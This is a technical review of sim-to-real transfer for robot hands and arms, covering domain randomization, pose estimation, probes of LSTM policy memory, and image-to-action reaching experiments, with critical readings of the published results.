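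The evidence is weaker than the medians suggest. Each median comes from one trained policy and ten trials. In the trials with vision, the policy trained with noise achieved between 1 and 46 rotations, and the one trained without it achieved between 0 and 20. A rank test on those twenty trials gives a p-value of about 0.08. Noise training plausibly helps, and later teams have built on it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

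### A Rubik's cube, with and without randomization

Akkaya and colleagues kept the two-part design for the Rubik's cube. Their vision network also had to report the angles of the six faces, since a face can't turn while a neighboring one is halfway through a turn. No network could do this from a single moment's images of an ordinary cube. The center sticker of a face looks identical after a quarter turn, so several states of the cube produce the same picture and the invertibility assumption fails. The team solved this by cutting a corner out of each center sticker on both the real and simulated cubes.

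They trained the network with a separate loss for each quantity, using squared error for position and orientation and a classification loss over small bins for the angles. They also trained a version without domain randomization, and later compared hand-picked ranges with ranges from automatic domain randomization (ADR). The table gives errors for the Rubik's cube. "Top face" is the angle of the face on top, and the ADR rows list the entropy, which measures average range width.

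| Training images | Simulated orientation | Real orientation | Real position | Real top face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.40 mm | 85.33° |
| Hand-picked ranges | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.47 mm | 15.92° |
| ADR, entropy −0.565 | 5.02° | 8.93° | 7.61 mm | 16.57° |
| ADR, entropy 0.511 | 15.68° | 8.44° | 7.30 mm | 15.81° |
| ADR, entropy 0.806 | 15.76° | 7.48° | 6.24 mm | 13.83° |

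The network trained without randomization was the most accurate in simulation, but on real images its reports of orientation and face angle were about as good as random guesses. Random guesses are off by an average of 126.5 degrees for orientation and 90 degrees for face angle. The network's position error on real images was larger than the width of the cube, which is about 57 millimeters.

Wider ranges reduced the real error, but by far less. As the ADR entropy rose from −0.565 to 0.806, the real orientation error fell from 8.93 to 7.48 degrees. Training time also rose, from 21 to 75 hours, so the wider ranges can't be credited with all of the improvement. The fairest comparison is with the network trained on hand-picked ranges for about 76 hours, whose error was a third of a degree higher. Results were similar for the plain block, where the orientation error fell from 6.99 to 5.09 degrees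 as the entropy rose from 0.922 to 1.420, and was 5.19 degrees with the hand-picked ranges.

Wider ranges made a much larger difference to the control policy. On the block task, the median number of successes on the real hand rose from 0.5 for the ADR policy with the lowest entropy to 42 for the one with the highest, which had also trained for much longer. Marker tracking supplied the pose, so this improvement is not evidence about vision and mostly reflects randomized physics and noise.

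For the full puzzle, the team compared two sources for the face angles: the vision network and a modified cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles to within about 6 degrees. The policy was the same in both cases, and cameras supplied the cube's pose. The hand made ten attempts with each source at a scramble that needed 43 successful moves, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. With the built-in sensors, it completed two attempts and averaged 26.8 successful moves. With vision alone, it completed none and averaged 12.8. The difference in completed attempts is small, but the averages differ in the same direction, and a likely reason is the vision network's top-face error of around 14 to 16 degrees on real images.

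### What the pose labels settle

The network trained without randomization had the same labels and the same kind of loss as the others, and it reported the pose very well as long as the images were simulated. So labels were enough to make a network represent pose, and randomization made that representation work on images from real cameras. OpenAI's hands show that engineers can make a pose estimate transfer, but not that randomization would produce one in a network that nobody trained to report pose. Neither team tested this by training a network on randomized images without pose labels. Akkaya and colleagues mentioned learning vision and control together as a possible next step.

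Training on pose labels also doesn't determine which visual cues the network uses. Squared error measures only how close the reported pose is to the right one, so a network can score well by relying on a mark beside the red face. The paint on the 2018 block is one such cue, which the engineers chose deliberately. If someone swapped the red and blue paint on the real block, the reported orientation would presumably change to match the paint. The real test images couldn't reveal reliance on an accidental cue either, because they came from the same cage and cameras that the simulator imitated.

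The policy receives no pixels, so a mark, a shadow or a change of background can affect it only by changing the reported pose. Its inputs also include the remaining rotation, which is what the reward measures. So if the system lost track of the block when the lighting changed, the estimator would almost certainly be at fault, and engineers can check the estimator directly against a ruler or a marker system. This is much harder with a policy that acts on images, because it reports no pose to compare with the true one.

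### Corrupting the pose on purpose

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) repeated the block task with a cheaper four-fingered hand and no markers. Their estimator, trained on five million rendered images, output the positions of the cube's eight corners in each camera's image rather than a pose. The software then used ordinary geometry to calculate the pose from those positions, ignoring any camera whose detected corners didn't fit the result.

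DeXtreme's training cameras could be almost anywhere in a thick half-shell around the hand, so that its estimator would also work with other camera layouts. OpenAI's network produced the pose directly and needed its cameras to stay within millimeters of their positions in the simulator. In the terms of the last section, DeXtreme's estimator was trained to track the cube over a much larger set $E$ of channel settings. Its average error in simulation was 5.3 degrees in rotation and 1.9, 4.1 and 6.9 millimeters along the three axes. Without markers, the team had no precise way to measure the error on real images.

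Handa and colleagues also recorded how the real hand held the cube when the estimator was unreliable, recreated those arrangements in simulation, and rendered many more images based on them, with more varied lighting. This is sensible engineering, but it means they adjusted the training distribution to include situations from the real robot.

Fingers often hid much of the cube, which made the estimated pose jump. To prepare the policy for this, the team had the simulator draw a probability between 0 and 0.3 for each episode and, at every step, replace the pose with a random one with that probability. The simulator also repeated old readings and updated the pose less often than the policy acted. As training went on, ADR raised the largest chance of a repeated reading from 5 to 47 percent and the longest interval between readings from one step to six.

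On the real hand, the best policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive successes in sets of ten trials on three days. A policy with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. OpenAI's 2018 hand averaged 15.2 with vision, but the hands and simulators differ too much for a close comparison.

Systems from 2026 still use the same method. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a policy moves an object to a requested position and orientation within the hand. In training, its pose readings have random errors of 10 millimeters per axis and 5 degrees, and arrive up to 150 milliseconds late. At each step, the reading has a 3 percent chance of dropping out, in which case the policy gets the previous one again. The system also calculates the object's velocity from these corrupted readings. *SERNF* (2026), which describes a method for fine-tuning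 policies on real robots, includes a hand that rotates a cube. The system finds points on the cube in a camera image, calculates the pose from them as DeXtreme did, and randomizes the pose heavily in simulation to compensate for estimation errors.

Corrupting the pose teaches the policy to act well when the estimate is wrong in ways the engineers anticipated, but it teaches nothing about images. The training doesn't cover errors they didn't anticipate, such as a large constant offset from a moved camera.

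### Estimating the state against imitating an expert

A common alternative, which Yin and colleagues used for their peg-inserting robot, is to train a second policy to copy a state-based expert's actions from images. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the copying is necessary. If the expert already works, one can freeze it and train only an estimator that converts images into the state the expert takes as input.

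They tested this in simulation on five tasks. For each task, they recorded 10,000 episodes of the expert and used the same recordings for every method. The table shows success rates in percent. The first column is for the best method that imitated the expert from images, and the second is for a policy that imitated it from the exact state, without images.

| Task | Imitation from images | Imitation from exact state | Estimator, state loss only | Estimator, state and action loss | Expert with exact state |
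|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves a ball | 50 | 85 | 85 | 95 | 96 |
| Arm pushes a cube | 6 | 46 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Arm tilts a maze tray | 36 | 24 | 90 | 93 | 97 |
| Arm tilts an open tray | 12 | 4 | 29 | 64 | 85 |
| Hand turns a cube | under 1 | under 1 | 79 | 77 | 83 |

The estimator's advantage is huge, but the second column shows that vision can't explain why imitation failed on the hand task. The policy failed even when it received the exact state, because it had not relearned the expert's way of moving. With three times as much training, imitation from the exact state rose to 87 percent on the cube-pushing task and 83 percent on the maze tray, but imitation never exceeded 7 percent on the hand. The comparison therefore mostly supports keeping a controller that works.

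The experiment's imitators also learned from a fixed set of recordings. Many practical systems instead let the imitator act, ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the imitator reaches, and train on the answers, which usually makes imitation more reliable.

The simulated comparison used the same rendering for training and testing, with domain randomization switched off, so it doesn't test transfer. To test transfer, Shcherba and colleagues trained an estimator on randomized images and ran it with the frozen expert on a real arm that pushed a cube to a goal. The system succeeded in 19 of 25 runs (76 percent), or 70 percent if two further attempts that stopped on a safety limit count as failures. In simulation, it succeeded in 99 percent of runs. The team attributed most of the difference to physics, since the real cube turned too far or not far enough when pushed. They ran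 no imitation policy on the real arm, so the result shows that the estimator transferred well enough to be useful, but not that it transferred better than imitation would have.

The last two estimator columns differ in their training loss. The state loss compares the estimated state with the true one. The action loss feeds the estimate to the frozen expert and compares the resulting action with the action the expert took. Write $\delta$ for the error in the estimated state and $J$ for the matrix of how much each part of the expert's action changes per small change in each input. For small errors, the action loss is approximately

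$$L_a \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta \,\right]$$

An error that wouldn't change the expert's action adds nothing to the action loss. If the expert ignored the height of a cube lying on a table, for instance, the corresponding entries of $J$ would be zero, and the estimator could report any height without penalty. On the open tray, starting with the state loss and gradually shifting to the action loss more than doubled the success rate, so a controller evidently doesn't need equal accuracy in every part of the state.

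Shcherba and colleagues also trained estimators on the action loss alone, without pose labels. Three such runs on the ball task differed only in their random starting point. One reached 95 percent success, and its median error in the ball's position relative to the goal was 0.83 centimeters, compared with 1.37 centimeters for the estimator trained on state labels. The other two had errors of meters and succeeded less than 6 percent of the time. No action-only run worked on the other four tasks.

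A network can learn to represent an object's position without position labels, but here this worked once and failed every other time. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because each input to the frozen expert already had a fixed physical meaning. A policy trained from scratch on images has no such inputs, so training puts even less pressure on it to represent position in any particular place in the network.

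### Which hands still estimate a pose in 2026

Explicit pose estimates remain common for hands that must bring an object to a particular orientation. *VOKE* (2026) estimates a cube's pose and velocity from each color image and passes them to a frozen policy trained in simulation on the true values. In simulation, the policy performed better when it received motion information as well as pose. *VOKE* also demonstrates the system on a real hand but reports no success counts.

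*SimToolReal* (2026) uses poses to describe the task as well. It treats tool use as moving the tool through a series of target poses, which a general-purpose pose estimator can extract from a video of a person. The same policy works for different tools, taking the object's pose and the next target pose as input.

Some teams avoid the problem of estimating pose from images by changing the object. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the cube carries printed square codes that standard software can read. The best policy still averaged only two successful reorientations before dropping the cube, so most of the difficulty of handling an object remains even when its pose is easy to read.

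Other hands use the pose only during training. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction*, gave their simulated expert a pose with noise, a constant bias, delays and dropouts. The student that copied the expert for use on the real robot received a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, with fingertip forces attached, but no current pose. It picked up a cube in 28 of 30 real trials, compared with 14 without vision and 11 without touch. With two toy ducks it had not trained on, it succeeded in 7 and 8 trials out of 30. The student may have come to rely on the shape of the training cube, or the ducks may just be harder to hold. Success rates alone can't show which, and the student doesn't report a pose that could be checked.

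DexMani, the system Chen and colleagues trained to twist caps and faucets, uses a policy that acts on features a network computes from camera images and touch, with no explicit pose estimate. On the real hand it unscrewed caps in 6 of 10 trials, rotated objects in 3 and turned faucets in 1.

A few hands use no cameras. In *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer*, a teacher policy that receives the cube's true pose learns to spin it about a vertical axis, and a student learns to copy the teacher from noisy finger-joint readings alone. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) uses a similar method, and its deployed policy receives only a history of joint readings. Spinning a cube continuously tolerates more error than stopping at a requested orientation. But these policies still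 have to keep the cube from falling, and their only evidence about it is how the finger joints have recently moved or failed to move.

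## What a policy's memory records about the world it is in

A robot hand without cameras has to infer where the cube is from the recent history of its joints. Randomized training gives every policy a reason to use history, because most of the randomized settings stay fixed for a whole episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a network with memory for this reason. In the first few seconds of handling a block, a policy with memory can learn how heavy the block is or how fast the index finger moves, and use this for the rest of the episode. If the simulator instead redrew the friction at every step, past slips would not help the policy predict the next one.

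The policy was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, from one step to the next. The network's weights don't change on the real robot, so any information it gathers about that particular robot has to be stored in those two lists.

### Two worlds that defeat a simple controller

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. An object's position on a line changes according to

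$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a \in \{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's push. Left alone, the object gets 10 percent further from the center at every step. In one world it stays on the same side, and in the other it jumps from side to side.

A controller with no memory that pushes in proportion to the current position, $u_t = k x_t$, can't work in both worlds. Each step multiplies the position by $a + k$, so the position shrinks only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. That requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 when $a = 1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when $a = -1.1$. A controller that remembers the previous position can use $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which works in both. Starting from 1 with no initial push, the positions are 1, 1.1, 1.00, 0.87 and 0.75 when $a = 1.1$, and the same numbers with alternating signs when $a = -1.1$.

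This controller never identifies which world it is in. A different one could, because with no initial push the ratio $x_1/x_0$ is exactly $a$, and it could then push by $-a x_t$ to stop the object immediately. Since both controllers need memory, a robot that does better with memory than without it has not, by that fact alone, been shown to have learned what kind of world it is in.

### Latent Markov decision processes

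A Markov decision process is a world where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model a randomized simulator as a latent Markov decision process, a set $\mathcal{U}$ of such worlds with the same states, actions and rewards. One world is picked at random at the start of each episode. The agent sees the state at every step but is never told which world it is in. Ideal training returns $\pi^*_{DR}$, the policy with the highest total reward averaged equally over the worlds in $\mathcal{U}$. The candidates include policies that choose actions based on everything the agent has seen so far.

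In a single known world, the best policy can ignore the past, since the current state already contains everything that matters. In a latent Markov decision process, the policy can use the past as evidence about which world it is in. If a cube has slipped twice under a light grip, the best next move may differ from the best move for a cube in the same position that hasn't slipped.

Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the reward that the policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world. With $M$ simulated worlds and episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that

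$$\text{Gap}(\pi^*_{DR}) = O\left( D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)} \right)$$

Here $D$ is the most steps needed, on average, to get from any state to any other. If episodes become four times longer, the bound on the gap roughly doubles while the available reward quadruples, so the loss per step shrinks. A policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case. If every two worlds differ noticeably in at least one situation, the gap grows only with powers of $\log H$. In the general case, Chen and colleagues show that every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$ in some set of worlds.

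The proof starts by constructing a policy that identifies its world, or at least learns efficiently how to act in it. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in each world. The ideal trained policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses over all $M$ worlds then add up to at most $MC$, so it loses at most $MC$ in the real one. This shows that the trained policy performs nearly as well as one that adapts to its world, but not how, and it may do so the way the −0.21 controller did.

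The assumptions are also strong. The real world has to be one of the simulated ones or, if there are infinitely many, the simulator has to draw worlds close to it reasonably often. The policy is assumed to see the exact state, so the theory covers unknown physics but not an unknown camera offset. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole attached to a moving cart, points out that the known bounds need a finite set of actions, whereas most robot control is continuous. The bounds also cover only reward. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a policy trained with domain randomization breaks a safety limit in the real world even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to it.

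*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, for the case where engineers first record data from the real robot and then fit the randomization ranges to it. With enough data that can distinguish the physical parameters, the fitted distribution provably converges to their true values. If the robot never lifts the cube, for example, the recordings may be consistent with many masses, and the distribution then converges only to the set of values that fit the data equally well. The paper also tightens the bound for clearly different worlds from $(\log H)^3$ to $\log H$. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists another 2025 proof, that domain randomization makes asymptotically optimal use of data for linear systems.

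Fitting the randomization ranges and giving the policy memory partly substitute for each other. If the fit narrows the simulator to one world, the policy's history contains no further information about the physics. With wide ranges, the policy has to infer during the episode what engineers could have measured beforehand.

### The hand with and without memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three versions of their block-turning system on the fully randomized simulator. Training used two networks, the policy itself and a value network that predicts future reward and isn't needed on the robot. Each could have an LSTM or be purely feed-forward, meaning that it sees only the current step. On the real hand, with marker tracking, the numbers of successive rotations in ten trials were:

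| Policy | Value network | Median | Mean | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Feed-forward | LSTM | 3.5 | 4.7 | 15, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 |
| Feed-forward | Feed-forward | 3 | 4.6 | 15, 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

The policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time. Rank tests of the LSTM policy against the other two give p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03, but this comparison assumes that only the networks differed. The team tested the three policies at different times, and the robot kept breaking and changing between experiments. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same 2018 policy on their modified robot for the 2019 paper, its median fell from 13 to 2, a larger drop than the one attributed to memory in the table.

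The simulated results are cleaner. With all randomizations on, the LSTM policy outperformed both feed-forward ones. With none, the LSTM and feed-forward policies reached the same performance in the same time. So the feed-forward network could turn a block, and memory became useful only when the worlds varied. Memory also can't have helped only by letting the policy work out how fast the block was moving, because that would have been useful in the plain simulator too.

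Memory may also have helped for another reason. Besides randomizing the physics, the simulator added fresh noise at every step and sometimes froze a tracking marker. Memory helps with both, by averaging readings or recalling where the marker last was, without the policy learning anything lasting about its world. Training networks with and without memory on random physics but no step-by-step noise would have distinguished between these explanations.

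### Probing the memory

A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. In 2018, the team found that after 5 seconds of handling, a probe could tell from the LSTM's hidden state whether the block was bigger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases. Block sizes varied by only 5 percent in either direction.

Akkaya and colleagues did this more systematically for both the plain block and the Rubik's cube. They ran each policy in many simulated worlds that differed in one quantity, and recorded the LSTM's state after 1, 30, 60 or 120 steps of 0.08 seconds. They added the hidden state $h$ and the cell state $c$ to get $z = h + c$, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 64 units, which has the form

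$$f_p(z) = \sigma\left(w^\top \max(0,\, Wz + b) + b_0\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability that quantity $p$ is above its average. They then tested the classifier on new worlds. Nothing in training had told the policy to store any of these quantities.

The quantities were cube size (46 to 64 millimeters for the block), gravity (6 to 14 m/s²), cube mass (23 to 179 grams) and the length of the simulator's time step (0.05 to 0.15 seconds). At the first step, accuracy was close to chance. It then rose quickly, passing 80 percent for cube size but staying at 50 to 60 percent for mass.

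The mass result may not show that the policy tracks mass at all. The team lists an average mass of 78 grams for the block, well below the middle of the range. If they drew masses uniformly, as they describe, a classifier that always answered "heavier than average" would be right 65 percent of the time for the block and 56 percent for the Rubik's cube. The team suggests that size matters more than mass for turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. They also found more information about mass in the block policy, which tosses the block around, than in the Rubik's cube policy, which moves more carefully. The policy may also be barely able to detect mass, since it has no force sensors and light cubes fall as fast as heavy ones.

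A finer probe sorted cube size into eight equal bins. An even guess among eight bins has an entropy of 3 bits. Within 5 seconds, the entropy of the probe's predictions had dropped by about 0.9 bits, and it eventually settled near 2. Two bits is as uncertain as an even guess among four bins, which here cover about 9 millimeters. So the memory held a rough estimate of the size, and Akkaya and colleagues took the leveling off as a sign that the policy stores only as much as it needs. That may be right, but entropy measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. They also trained this probe only on states from 4.8 seconds into the episode, so its confidence at other times is harder to interpret.

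Probes were also more accurate on policies trained in more varied simulations. The table shows how often a probe correctly predicted the block's size after 4.8 seconds, for four policies trained with automatic domain randomization (ADR). Higher entropy means wider randomization ranges.

| ADR entropy | Training time | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.881 | 0.64 days | 0.68 |
| −0.135 | 4.37 days | 0.75 |
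| 0.126 | 13.76 days | 0.79 |
| 0.305 | Longer run at larger scale | 0.83 |

The standard errors are between 0.014 and 0.027, so the trend is real, but its cause is less clear. The policies in the upper three rows are snapshots of a single run, so variety and training time rose together. If the team probed each policy over its own range of sizes, the question also got easier further down the table, because fewer blocks in a wide range are close to average.

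Accuracy above chance shows that the memory contains information about size, but not that the policy uses that information or had to remember it from earlier steps. When the fingers hold a cube from both sides, the distance between them roughly indicates its size, and the policy receives the fingertip positions as input at the same step. Comparing the result with that of a probe trained on those inputs alone would show how much the memory adds.

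### Wiping the memory, changing the world

To test whether the memory affects behavior, Akkaya and colleagues interfered with it, using 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the Rubik's cube 50 times. Without interference, flips took about 1.6 seconds longer on average at the start than the roughly 4 seconds they eventually settled at, and the hand was much more likely to fail early on. The time averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in hard worlds would have dropped out of the average along the way, and even a policy that couldn't adapt would have seemed to speed up.

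After the 10th flip and again after the 30th, the team did one of three things:

- **They reset the memory.** The next flip took longer, and then the times came down again. The delay was smaller than at the start of an episode, and the failure rate stayed close to zero, which the team put down to the cube already lying well in the hand.
- **They redrew the randomized settings** and left the memory alone. Flips again slowed down and recovered, but this time failures rose more than after a reset.
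- **They disabled a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never quite caught up with one whose joint had been broken from the start. The team's guesses were that the memory had already locked in some information, or that the other policy had simply had more time to learn about its broken joint.

The reset shows that the policy uses its memory, because nothing else changed. But it erases any information about cube size together with the smoothed estimate of the cube's pose and any trace of the current movement. A policy whose memory held only the last half second would also perform worse after a reset, but it would recover within half a second. The slower recovery, over several flips, is consistent with the memory holding longer-lasting information.

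Changing the world is a better test of what the memory contains than wiping the memory, which only removes information. A policy that remembers the old world can be misled by it, and the extra failures are what one would expect if the policy kept making moves suited to the old physics. Part of the rise is probably because hands that survive ten flips tend to be in easy worlds, so a newly drawn world is harder on average. The team also describes redrawing all the randomized parameters, which would include those for sensor noise, so the extra failures can't be attributed to physics alone.

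A more precise test would change one quantity at a time, or edit the memory directly. If researchers copied the memory from a run with a large cube into a run with a small one, a policy that uses remembered size should open its fingers too wide.

The real robot showed hints of the same adaptation. Both the 2018 and the 2019 teams noticed that the hand tended to drop the object early in a trial. The 2019 team also saw drops after the hand had been stuck on one face for a while, and guessed that by then the memory had lost its information about flipping. They didn't measure either effect.

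### Memory as belief

An ideal memory would hold the agent's belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has seen and done. The belief contains all that the agent needs from its past to act optimally, so a natural question is whether trained networks end up computing it.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measures how much information a network's memory contains about the belief, in bits of mutual information. In one task, the agent learns at the entrance of a T-shaped maze whether the treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor of length 50, and must then turn toward the treasure. The belief in this maze carries at most 6.67 bits. The best agents' memories reached about 6.5, and no network with fewer than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward.

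Another of their tasks is closer to a randomized simulator. The agent walks on a mountain and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. It starts out facing one of four directions at random and isn't told which, so it has to infer the direction from how its altitude changes as it walks. The reward rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, with a correlation of 0.60. The mutual information covers the agent's whole belief, including its position, so it doesn't isolate what the agent knew about its direction.

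Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that wandered randomly and had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This supports Akkaya and colleagues' idea that a policy keeps only the information it needs.

These results may not fully carry over to the robot hands. Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks to predict the future reward of every action, which generally takes more information than choosing the best one. To choose well in the maze, an agent needs to remember little more than "up" or "down", but the networks' memories also held its position in the corridor, which affects the predicted reward. OpenAI trained its hands with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and used a separate network to predict reward. Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar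 results for such methods but left testing this to future work.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical of probes in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, because a successful probe shows only a correlation. They used a stricter test on small tasks with a known optimal solution, such as choosing between two slot machines. They trained one network to translate the agent's memory into the optimal belief and another to translate it back. Then they measured the translation errors and how much reward changed when actions came from the translated state instead of the original. The memory and the optimal belief count as equivalent only if translation works well in both directions.

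Ordinary recurrent agents often failed this test even when they played optimally. An agent can fail by storing more than the belief. Three wins and two losses on a slot machine justify the same belief in any order, but a network may reach a different internal state for each order. Such a memory supports good decisions in training, and a probe could read the odds from it, but it looks more like a collection of remembered histories than an estimate of the odds. When Kuo and colleagues also trained the memory to predict upcoming observations and rewards, it came closer to the optimal belief and the agents generalized better.

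Roboticists who want a hidden parameter often estimate it explicitly instead of relying on the policy's memory to encode it. According to *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), a common approach is to train a policy that receives the true parameters as inputs, then estimate them from the history of observations when the robot runs. Engineers know what the estimate represents and can check it, as with the hands' separate pose networks.

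### An offset that memory could find

The probes of the OpenAI hands covered cube size, gravity, mass and time step, which all belong to the simulated physics. They therefore give no evidence that a policy had inferred a property of its own sensors. The policy had the opportunity to do so, because the errors in the simulated pose readings included a part that stayed constant for a whole episode, as the cube's size did.

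A policy with memory can work out such an offset, which it couldn't do from a single reading. Suppose a camera reads the object at 8 cm, and the gripper, which the camera can't see, touches the object at 5 cm according to accurate joint sensors. The camera's reading must be 3 cm too high. If the object then slides and the camera reads 2 cm, a policy that remembers the offset reaches for −1 cm, where the object is. The best policy without memory, from the earlier camera example, moves halfway to the reading, to 1 cm, and misses by 2 cm. A robot hand could do something similar whenever its fingers touch the cube.

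The policy could also manage without remembering the offset, by choosing grips that work even when the reading is a few millimeters off. Akkaya and colleagues' procedure could partly distinguish these two cases if the probe predicted the offset instead of cube size. Changing only the offset mid-episode would then test whether the policy uses the information the probe finds. A policy that relies on a remembered offset should misplace its fingers by the amount of the change and correct itself after a few contacts, while one that merely tolerates offsets should do about as well right after the change as before.

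## Policies trained directly from images to actions

A single network that turns camera images into movements is scored during training only on its movements. If such a policy ends up tracking the object, it did not learn to do so from pose labels. Image-to-action policies are therefore a fairer test of the argument from randomization than OpenAI's robot hands.

### Two arms and a red ball

In 2019, Dai and colleagues trained agents to reach for a red ball with two simulated robot arms. The ball lay somewhere in a 21-by-31-centimeter area of a table for the Fetch arm, and hung anywhere in a 40-centimeter cube beside the robot's base for the Jaco arm. Each agent received one 64-by-64-pixel color image per step and earned a single point for bringing the end of the arm within 10 centimeters of the ball's center. Half of the agents also received readings from the arm's joints, while the rest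 had to locate the arm from the image alone.

The team trained five agents on the simulator's plain graphics and five on graphics in which the colors and textures of the robot, table, floor and sky changed at every step. For both groups, the ball stayed red, the camera and the light on the ball stayed fixed, and no second object appeared. The team tested the agents on a fixed grid of ball positions. The accompanying table gives success rates in percent.

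| Arm | Surfaces in training | Joint readings | Plain scene | Red cube added | Light dimmed | Camera moved 20 cm | Arm invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Plain | No | 100 | 78 | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch | Plain | Yes | 100 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch | Random | No | 98 | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Fetch | Random | Yes | 100 | 96 | 98 | 15 | 2 |
| Jaco | Plain | No | 100 | 27 | 87 | 39 | 0 |
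| Jaco | Plain | Yes | 100 | 26 | 59 | 40 | 0 |
| Jaco | Random | No | 65 | 64 | 47 | 14 | 1 |
| Jaco | Random | Yes | 99 | 97 | 44 | 36 | 92 |

The agents with random surfaces mostly ignored a red cube as wide as the ball, while most of those with plain surfaces did badly. The plain-surface Jaco agents also did worse when the extra object was a yellow ball (28 and 45 percent), and less so when it was blue (72 and 91 percent). Since yellow pixels contain red, unlike blue ones, these agents were probably tracking any large patch containing red.

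Nearly all the agents failed when the camera was moved. A Fetch policy that ignored the image and always moved to the middle of the area would come within 10 centimeters of the ball about 48 percent of the time, so a score between 0 and 15 percent means that the image was misleading the agents. They probably reached for where the ball would have been if the camera had not moved. For the Jaco arm, random surfaces gave no protection against a moved camera.

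An agent that subtracted the arm's place in the picture from the ball's, as in the gripper example, should have coped better. The agents without joint readings had to find their arm in the picture anyway, so they could have learned to do this, but they scored 9 and 14 percent with random surfaces. With a camera that never moves, linking each spot in the image to a fixed spot in the room works just as well in training. The last Jaco group had a different problem. It succeeded 92 percent of the time with an invisible arm, so it must have located its arm through the joint sensors. A shifted camera then corrupts the ball's position but not the arm's, and the error no longer cancels. (The shift also changes the perspective, so some failures may just come from an unfamiliar picture.)

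In dimmer light, random surfaces helped the Fetch agents a lot, but the Jaco agents did worse with them than without. The Jaco agents may have done worse because the ball's exact shade of red becomes the most dependable cue when everything else in the image keeps changing color, and dimming the light alters that shade. The team didn't test this explanation.

The Jaco agents with random surfaces and no joint readings are also the ones that did worse on the simulator's default look, dropping from nearly perfect on random surfaces to 65 percent on plain ones. To check whether the constantly changing textures caused this gap, the team trained more agents whose surfaces changed only between episodes, but the gap remained.

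### The cube in nine places

The resistance to distractors looks much weaker in a separate experiment, where Dai and colleagues tested the best agent of each kind with the distractor in nine different places. With the red cube, the agents trained on random surfaces succeeded in 41 to 50 percent of trials, compared with 64 to 97 percent in the main test. The agents trained on plain surfaces succeeded in 18 to 44 percent. With the yellow ball, the agents trained on random surfaces succeeded in 69 to 91 percent of trials, and those trained on plain surfaces in 31 to 79 percent.

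Dai and colleagues pointed out that success varied little among the nine distractor locations, and concluded that location hardly matters. But this doesn't explain why the averages were so much lower than in the main test. Randomization still helped, though for the Fetch arm it raised success by only 6 to 14 percentage points with the red cube. A success rate near 50 percent is roughly what one would expect from an agent that can't tell the cube from the ball and heads for either. Such confusion would be unsurprising, since nothing in training required an agent to tell a red ball from another red object of the same size.

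### Inside the networks

To see what the networks had learned, the team also made a saliency map for the best agent of each kind by covering patches of the input image. Covering the distractor changed the output of the Fetch agents trained with plain surfaces but generally not of those trained with random surfaces, which fits the idea that randomization taught agents to ignore irrelevant objects.

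The saliency maps didn't match performance very well. The map of the Fetch agent with random surfaces and joint readings showed a response to the red cube, but the cube hurt this agent less than it hurt the agent without joint readings, whose map showed no response. One plain-surface Jaco agent's map showed a strong response to the cube and another's showed hardly any, but both agents lost more than 70 points of success. One Fetch agent's map showed no reliance on the gripper, but making the arm invisible cut its success to 2 percent. Dai and colleagues therefore warned against using saliency maps alone. A map records how much the output changes when an image patch disappears, which can differ from how much the patch matters for reaching the ball.

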